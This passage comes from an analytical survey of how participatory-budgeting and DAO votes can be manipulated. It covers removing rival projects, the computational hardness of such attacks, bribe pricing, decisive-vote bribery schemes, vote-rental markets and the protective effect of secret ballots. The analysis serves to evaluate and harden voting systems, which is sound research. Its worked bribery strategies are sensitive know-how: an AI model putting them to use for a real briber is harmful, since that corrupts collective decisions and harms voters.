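where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the first option, the rule funds project $j$. In the second, it does not, which takes a removal only if the project would still have fitted. (The formula printed in the paper sometimes counts a removal for a project that the rule would have skipped anyway.) The process starts with the full budget and no removals. Just before it reaches the favourite, one looks for the smallest number of removals that leaves enough money. For $p_5$, no removals leave 0, and one removal can leave 3, 5 or 25.

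The table of values has one entry for each project and each possible amount of money, so the method is fast unless prices are enormous numbers. Under Phragmén and Equal Shares there is no fixed order to follow, because each purchase changes who can pay for what. The paper's results for finding the fewest removals are:

| Rule | All prices equal | Prices of moderate size | Prices of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
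| Greedy by approvals | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Greedy by approvals per cost | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Phragmén | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Equal Shares | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The same table holds for adding projects instead of removing them, and for attacks that aim to make a winner lose.

In 543 real votes, 47% of the losing projects under greedy by approvals would have been funded if at most three well-chosen rivals had been removed. The share was 43% under Phragmén, 40% under Equal Shares and 37% under greedy by approvals per cost. In most of these cases, removing one rival was enough.

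The number of removals can be misleading, though, because the proposers of an expensive project have probably prepared it carefully, so it is unlikely to drop out over a missed form. The paper therefore also considers the set of rivals with the lowest total cost whose removal would get a project funded. In Warsaw's citywide vote of 2023, some losing projects needed very expensive rivals removed, while others needed only a few cheap ones removed.

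A third version removes rivals at random and records how often the project wins. This also helps identify a project's main rival. In a 2019 vote in Warsaw's Ursynów district, project 1806 had almost no chance of winning under greedy by approvals unless project 210 was removed. Under Phragmén, the main rival can be another losing project, because that project may get the money freed by removing others.

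The paper compared the chance of winning after random removals with two of the older measures, the price cut and the number of added voters who approve only the losing project. The correlations, with up to three random removals, were:

| Rule | Price cut and added votes | Removals and price cut | Removals and added votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by approvals | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Greedy by approvals per cost | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
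| Phragmén | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Equal Shares | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The two older measures agree best under greedy by approvals per cost, where halving the price improves a project's rank as much as doubling its approvals. They agree least under greedy by approvals, where a lower price never moves a project up the list. The measure based on random removals correlates only moderately with either, partly because many losing projects have no chance of being funded after one, two or three removals. It mainly distinguishes among the projects that came close to being funded.

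### Hardness as protection

The hardness proofs rely on votes that no city would hold. The proof for greedy by approvals uses only two voters, and each price encodes a list of items, with one digit per item. A vote of this kind with 42 projects would have prices above a quintillion. In a vote of Wieliczka's size, the table of values for a greedy rule would have 64 million entries, which a laptop could handle easily. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* computed the exact minimum number of removals for every losing project in all 543 votes, under both greedy rules, in less than 51 minutes.

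Real votes are often small as well. Of the 730 votes in Pabulib when Boehmer and colleagues studied random flips, 224 had at most ten projects. Their exact method for counting successful flips under greedy by approvals takes on the order of $3^m$ steps for $m$ projects, ignoring some further factors. That is about 59,000 steps for ten projects, but a 72-digit number for 150.

Schierreich and Sornat prove that when prices can be any size, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor of $m^{1-\epsilon}$ of the minimum number of removals under the greedy rules, for any $\epsilon>0$, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution (P = NP). With 100 projects, $m^{0.9}$ is about 63, so a guarantee within that factor would be little better than advice to remove everything. Their proof builds votes in which either $N$ removals are enough or at least $N^3$ are necessary, and telling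 the two apart solves an NP-complete problem. These votes again have only three voters, and include $N^3$ projects that each cost exactly one unit more than the favourite.

They conclude that organisers should use exact methods and take advantage of what real votes have in common. If removing a few projects is enough, organisers can try every small set. If the projects also have few different prices, organisers only need to decide how many of each price to remove at each stage, then remove those the rule would reach first. Few different prices are plausible because proposers often ask for a round number or the maximum allowed, as the proposer of project 21 did in Wieliczka. The evidence that most projects need no more than ten removals is less complete, because the published breakdown groups together all projects that need four or more, and these make up more than half of the losers under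 each rule.

Under Phragmén and Equal Shares, the problem is NP-complete even with equal prices, but a computer can still try every small set of projects. The largest vote in the data had 160 projects, which makes about 670,000 sets of three. Trying every set of up to three projects in all 543 votes took 38,000 hours of processor time for Phragmén, or about 70 hours per vote on average, and 5,000 hours for Equal Shares. An attacker interested in one project could stop at the first success. Trying every set of ten from 160 projects would take about two quadrillion runs, which is out of reach, but getting ten rivals off the ballot would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing time.

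Secrecy is a greater obstacle, because a city has the complete ballots only after the vote. Next year's projects and voters will be different, so an attacker would have to rely on a forecast. Two approvals could change the outcome of a vote as close as the one in Wrzeciono-Młociny, but an attacker whose forecast was wrong about a quarter of a percent of the approvals could easily expect the wrong winner.

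## From tokens moved to the price of a bribe

Two approvals would have changed the result in Wrzeciono-Młociny, but that number doesn't show how much two residents would have charged for them. Bribery cost counts every token or approval as equally expensive, and control cost counts every voter as equally expensive. Real bribes may be priced per token or approval, per voter, or in some other way.

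A price per token suits markets where people rent out votes attached to a currency, because someone with twice as many tokens has twice as many votes to sell. A price per voter suits Optimism's rounds better, because a badgeholder who sold votes risked losing the badge whether the deal covered ten tokens or the whole ballot. Voters may also charge according to what they would lose if the briber succeeded, so someone who works on project C would want more for helping A than someone who doesn't care about the outcome.

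In the running example, whom a briber should approach depends on how bribes are priced. The table gives the cheapest way to raise A's share by 10 points at some invented prices.

| Price | Mean rule | Plain median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar per token | 50 dollars, to any voters | 10 dollars, to voter 3 |
| 20 dollars per voter | 20 dollars, to any one voter | 20 dollars, to voter 1, 2 or 3 |
| Per token: 8 dollars for voter 3, 3 for voter 2, 1 for the others | 50 dollars, to voter 1, 4 or 5 | 30 dollars, to voter 1 |

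At a flat fee per voter, the median no longer looks cheap to bribe. When voters set their own prices, the cheapest attack on the median moves 30 tokens, three times the bribery cost, because moving voter 3's ten tokens would cost 80 dollars. Under the square-root rule, the attack that moves the fewest tokens moves 58 across two voters, but bribing voter 1 alone produces the same rise with 67. Bribing voter 1 alone is cheaper if each voter charges a fee worth more than nine tokens on top of the price per token.

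Fees matter more in a large electorate. Let $F$ be a fixed fee per voter and $P$ the price of all the tokens on one ballot. In the earlier case of 145 voters and a project that none of them supports, getting it 1% of the budget costs

$$
2F+1.45P \quad\text{(mean)}, \qquad 73F+0.73P \quad\text{(median)}.
$$

The median is cheaper to bribe only if $F$ is less than about 1% of $P$.

When prices depend on stakes, a briber may pay mild opponents more than strong ones. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991) shows this for lobbyists who can offer each legislator a different sum. They pay the most to legislators who slightly oppose the change, because strong supporters will vote for it anyway and strong opponents cost more than they are worth.

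### When quadratic voting makes bribes cheaper

In the simulations of Optimism's rules, the square-root rule usually took more tokens to bribe than the mean rule. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, prove a theorem that seems to imply the opposite. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs its rules and treasury through programs on a blockchain.

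The theorem concerns yes-or-no votes. Member $i$ holds $t_i$ tokens of the group's currency and has a vote of weight $t_i$ under ordinary token voting, or $\sqrt{t_i}$ under quadratic voting. The square root increases a member's share of the total weight if

$$
\frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j}<\frac{\sqrt{t_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{t_j}},
$$

which is true of small holders. A member who gains $u$ from one outcome loses $u$ from the other, so the price of switching that member's vote is $2u$ plus a trifle. According to the theorem, a briber with a fixed sum controls a larger part of the vote under quadratic voting if and only if some members gain weight while their stakes stay the same. The printed proof covers only the "if". A corollary adds that guaranteeing the outcome becomes cheaper when such members hold more than the fraction of tokens that decides the vote.

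Suppose one member holds 36 tokens and 16 others hold four each, 100 in all. Each small holder wants 10 dollars as a bribe, and the large holder wants 500. Under token voting, a briber needs more than 50 tokens and can buy 13 small holders for 130 dollars. Under quadratic voting, the large holder has a weight of 6 and each small holder has a weight of 2, 38 in all. The briber can now get a majority by buying ten small holders for 100 dollars.

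The result depends on small holders not noticing or not caring that their votes now count for more. If they raised their prices in line with their weight, each would ask for 13.16 dollars and the ten would cost about 132, so the saving would disappear. Austgen and colleagues expect prices to rise in communities whose members take votes seriously, but not where members have little interest. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, restate the theorem with the same condition. (Voting-bloc entropy, the main subject of both papers, measures how evenly tokens are spread among groups of voters with the same interests.)

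The corollary also depends on the briber buying only from small holders. If the large holder in the example is indifferent and sells for 1 dollar, the briber pays 41 dollars under token voting, for the large holder and four others. Under quadratic voting the briber pays 71 dollars, because the large holder's vote carries less weight and the briber needs seven others.

The theorem and the simulations are compatible because they vary different things. In Optimism's rounds, every badgeholder had the same number of tokens. In a yes-or-no vote, each would have a weight of $1/n$ with or without the square root, so nobody gains weight and the theorem doesn't apply. The simulations took the square root of each entry on a ballot and counted the tokens moved, regardless of what voters might charge. If a DAO used square roots to divide a budget and its voting members had unequal holdings, moving a share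 of the budget could take more tokens, while the people holding those tokens could sell their votes for less.

The theorem's logic carries over to control, because voters who spread their tokens widely have more weight under the square-root rule. If they charge no more than other opponents to stay home, a briber gets more for the money by paying them first.

### Paying only for decisive votes

Austgen and colleagues assume that voters charge for their whole stake in the outcome. But one vote seldom decides the outcome, and a briber can exploit that. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, describes three neighbours who own a green area together and a developer who wants to buy it for very little. The sale needs two votes, and each neighbour would lose $\theta$ if it went through. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, plus $\theta$ if that vote is decisive.

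Each neighbour considers what the other two might do. If the other two vote the same way, they decide the outcome, and a yes earns the neighbour a penny. If they split, a yes causes the sale, but the developer covers the neighbour's loss and adds a penny. Voting yes is better in every case, so all three vote yes. The sale passes 3–0, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three pennies. Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbours unless they can sign binding contracts with one another.

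The scheme works for a committee of any size, but not if the decision must be unanimous, because every yes is then decisive. It also requires the briber to see how each person voted, to be believed, and to have enough money to pay if some votes do turn out to be decisive. If the briber can only promise a sum for each yes, or a sum if the proposal passes, the price for $N$ voters ($N$ odd) rises to

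$$
\frac{N+1}{2}\,\theta .
$$

That is $2\theta$ for the three neighbours and $73\theta$ for 145 voters. The bribe can still be less than the harm done, since each voter the briber doesn't pay loses $\theta$.

The same method works on a median that divides a budget. Suppose all five voters in the running example cast the ballot (20, 40, 40), and each would lose 1 dollar for every point A gains. To raise A's median to 30, the briber must get three voters to move ten tokens each. Any of the three could undo the whole rise by refusing, so each needs 10 dollars, and the briber pays 30 dollars. If the briber approaches four voters instead, no single refusal changes the median. The briber can then offer each voter a penny, plus compensation for whatever effect that voter's change turns out to have. All four accept, no compensation is due, and the briber pays four cents. The attack that moves the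 fewest tokens, 30, therefore costs 750 times as much as the one that moves 40.

The briber can't save money this way under the mean rule. Each ten tokens raise A's share by 2 points whatever the other voters do, so the briber owes 2 dollars for each of the five blocks of ten, or 10 dollars in all, while the five voters together lose 50. In this example, the briber has to move 30 tokens under the median and 50 under the mean. The gap is wider when offers depend on the voter being decisive, because the bribe then costs four cents under the median and still costs 10 dollars under the mean.

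### Buying more than a majority

Dal Bó's briber has no competitor. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) adds a second vote buyer who wants the opposite outcome, and whichever buyer is losing always gets a last chance to buy votes back. The paper shows that a larger coalition can be cheaper to buy than a bare majority, which was the most that buyers had usually been predicted to pay for.

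A simplified case explains why. Let $n$ voters be indifferent to the outcome, and let $h$ be the number needed for a majority. The first buyer pays $k$ of them to vote yes. A rival who values a no at $W$ can then win by buying back $k-h+1$ of those votes. To make that unprofitable, the first buyer must have paid each voter at least $W/(k-h+1)$, so the total is

$$
\frac{kW}{k-h+1}.
$$

With five voters and $W=30$, bribing a bare majority of three costs 90, because the rival needs to win back only one of them and would spend 30 on that one. Bribing four voters costs 60, and bribing all five costs 50. With 145 voters, bribing a bare majority costs $73W$, but bribing everyone costs just under $2W$.

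Extra voters cost more to bribe when they dislike the proposal, so the cheapest coalition can be any size from a bare majority to the whole assembly. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) showed that Groseclose and Snyder's condition for bare majorities was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the error in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), and repaired the result by assuming that the winning buyer leaves some coalition members unpaid.

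The median rule gives a briber the same reason to buy more votes than needed, since extra votes above the target protect it against a rival who pushes other votes down. Under the mean rule, a rival can cancel each bought token by moving one token back, however many voters the first briber has paid. Extra votes therefore don't make the result cheaper to defend, although they bring the project more money.

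### What votes have sold for

Vote buying in DAOs is partly public, so some prices are on record. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, a report by Colebrander and Nave for the news site DL News, collects prices from LobbyFi. This marketplace lets holders of a DAO's currency hand over their votes and earn a return when someone rents them. Its largest market in early 2025 was Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, where it controlled about 19 million votes, or 8% to 15% of those cast on a typical proposal.

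A buyer could take LobbyFi's whole block of votes at a fixed price. For proposals between February and late March 2025, that price ranged from about $1,000 to about $52,000, or from $0.05 to $2.53 per thousand votes. In one week of February, LobbyFi asked 13.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for its votes on a grant programme and 0.45 ETH for nearly the same block on a programme of security audits, a thirtyfold difference that a fixed price per token would not have produced. LobbyFi said it generally charged 1% of the expected gain when a proposal had an identifiable beneficiary, and otherwise compared its price with the cost of borrowing the currency.

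These figures are mostly asking prices. LobbyFi would have earned 81 ETH if it had sold its votes on every proposal in the first quarter of 2025, but it sold only 5.2 ETH worth. Over 92% of its votes came from one wallet, and its staff decided which proposals to list. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what an engaged voter would charge to vote against their own judgement.

People offered far more for votes in a dispute that mattered to them. In 2022 thieves took 80 million dollars from lending pools run by Tribe DAO, which voted to compensate the victims and then reversed the decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had together lost about 21 million dollars. They publicly offered token holders about 10 cents per token to support repayment, more than 9 million dollars in total. The offer came to 100 dollars per thousand votes, about 40 times LobbyFi's highest price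 in those two months. Tribe DAO then approved full repayment, which Colebrander and Nave attribute to the campaign.

In a yes-or-no vote, a block of votes is valuable to a buyer only if it decides the result. Most Arbitrum proposals passed or failed with over 80% agreement, so LobbyFi's votes would rarely have changed the result. When the mean rule divides a budget, every vote brings the buyer some money, even without a majority. Hidden Hand, which has handled over $35 million in openly advertised bribes, is the vote market closest to this case. Its customers pay for votes that direct newly issued currency to particular trading pools, usually in proportion to the votes each pool receives. Many offer a fixed amount per vote, which makes sense when each vote has about the same effect. In this kind of market, the number of tokens moved is a good guide to the price of a bribe.

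No comparable price exists for a badgeholder's ballot. A briber should pay at most what the ballot can bring in, which was about 145,000 OP under the mean rule in Round 2. At LobbyFi's 1%, the price would have been 1,450 OP. A badgeholder with a reputation to protect could have asked for many times that and still left the briber a large profit.

### Secret ballots and reputation

Secrecy removes the cheapest bribe in Dal Bó's model, because a briber who can't see individual votes can't tell whose was decisive. The briber can still promise to pay if the proposal passes, but that bribe costs $\frac{N+1}{2}\theta$ instead of almost nothing.

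It also protects voters from blame. Suppose that people who vote for a harmful proposal in public lose an amount $\lambda$, for instance because their constituents replace them. If the ballot is secret, constituents can't tell who was responsible and replace the whole committee when the proposal passes. For three voters, the price of the decision is then

$$
\min\{2(\theta+\lambda),\,3\lambda\}\ \text{ in public}, \qquad 2(\theta+\lambda)\ \text{ in secret}.
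$$

With $\theta=10$, the prices are:

| Loss from blame ($\lambda$) | Public votes | Secret votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 |

The price of a bribe is higher under secret voting than under public voting until $\lambda$ reaches $2\theta$, after which the two prices are equal. Dal Bó still prefers public votes where blame is strong, because constituents can then remove corrupt members and keep honest ones. That requires the people assigning blame to recognise a bad vote. Optimism's badgeholders represented only themselves and voted from pseudonymous wallets, which puts them nearer the top of the table, where secrecy helps most.

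A briber can judge voters as a group even when the ballot is secret. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* models a broker who pays future bribes only if a candidate's total reaches a threshold. The broker doesn't need to see anyone's vote, as long as the organisers publish results for small groups. Round 5's categories were such groups, with about 37 voters each. Under a mean rule, one whole ballot controlled 2.7% of a category's budget, so a briber who had paid five voters could have checked for a rise of up to 13.5 percentage points.

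Some DAOs use a weaker form of secrecy called shielded voting, which hides votes until the poll closes and then reveals them. Fábrega and colleagues point out that this privacy is only temporary. It keeps a briber from finding the voters near the median while there is still time to pay them, but the briber can check afterwards whether voters voted as agreed. Even permanent secrecy fails if voters let the briber, or a program acting for the briber, vote for them.

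The evidence on reputation is mostly indirect. Colebrander and Nave rate the risk of collusion among Arbitrum's 16 largest delegates as low, although together they controlled about 190 million votes, nearly enough to pass almost anything. Many of these delegates are publicly known and would have a lot to lose. The rating is based on the absence of known cases, but secret deals would also leave no known cases. Reputation also does little to restrain people who hand their votes to a marketplace, because the marketplace casts the vote and the criticism falls on it.

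### Assigning voters at random

When organisers decide by lot who votes on which projects, as in Round 5, a briber who pays in advance wastes money on voters assigned to other categories, but those assigned to the right category have more influence.

Under the mean rule, these two effects cancel. Suppose a briber pays $k$ of 111 voters before the draw. On average $k/3$ of them land in the right category, where each controls $1/37$ of the money:

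$$
\frac k3\cdot\frac1{37}=\frac{k}{111}.
$$

The $k$ voters would have controlled the same amount if everyone had voted in every category. The draw makes that amount less certain but no smaller on average. A briber who waits until after the draw, or who promises to pay only those who land in the right category, needs a third as many paid voters as before. Random assignment therefore raises the price only if voters learn their category too late for anyone to approach them, or if they can't prove which one they were given.

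Optimism planned an experiment comparing 100 voters drawn at random with 100 chosen through personal trust, to see which group's ballots varied more. The result was still pending when Fábrega and colleagues wrote about it, and more varied ballots would not by themselves show that voters were harder to bribe.

### Voting on metrics

Voting on metrics, as in Round 4, makes it harder to aim a bribe at one project. In GovXS's model, from *Metrics-Based Voting* (2025), voters settle a weight $a_f$ for each metric $f$, and project $j$ has a value $v_{j,f}$ on that metric. Its score is

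$$
\sum_f a_f\,v_{j,f}.
$$

If the weights add up to 1 and each value is the project's share of the total for that metric, the scores are shares of the budget. Moving a weight of $\delta$ from metric $g$ to metric $f$ changes project $j$'s share by $\delta\,(v_{j,f}-v_{j,g})$.

A project with 5% of all transaction fees and 1% of all users gets 3% of the budget when the two metrics have equal weights. To raise that to 4%, a briber must move a quarter of the total weight from users to fees. If the weights are averages of the voters' choices, this takes 25% of the voters' tokens, compared with 1% in a direct vote under the mean rule. No bribe can raise the project's share above 5%, which is what it would get if only fees counted.

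The factor of 25 overstates the protection. Every project with a larger share of fees than of users gains from the same bribe, so several of them could share the cost. A project can also inflate its own numbers instead of bribing voters. GovXS gives the example of developers who submit many trivial code changes because the formula rewards recent activity. Which approach is cheaper depends on the metric, and an organiser who makes bribery harder may only cause attackers to inflate the data instead.

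Medians also lose their strategyproofness in general, according to GovXS. A voter who cares how much money the projects get may do better by misstating how important a metric is. GovXS's preliminary results on the cost of attacks suggest that finding some attacks is weakly NP-hard, which usually means the problem is hard only when the numbers involved are very large.

The ballot format can undo part of the protection. In Optimism's 2025 round for software development tools, voters approved or rejected ready-made formulas instead of setting weights. When two formulas are nearly tied, a few approvals can switch the whole budget from one to the other, and a briber can again offer to pay only for decisive votes.
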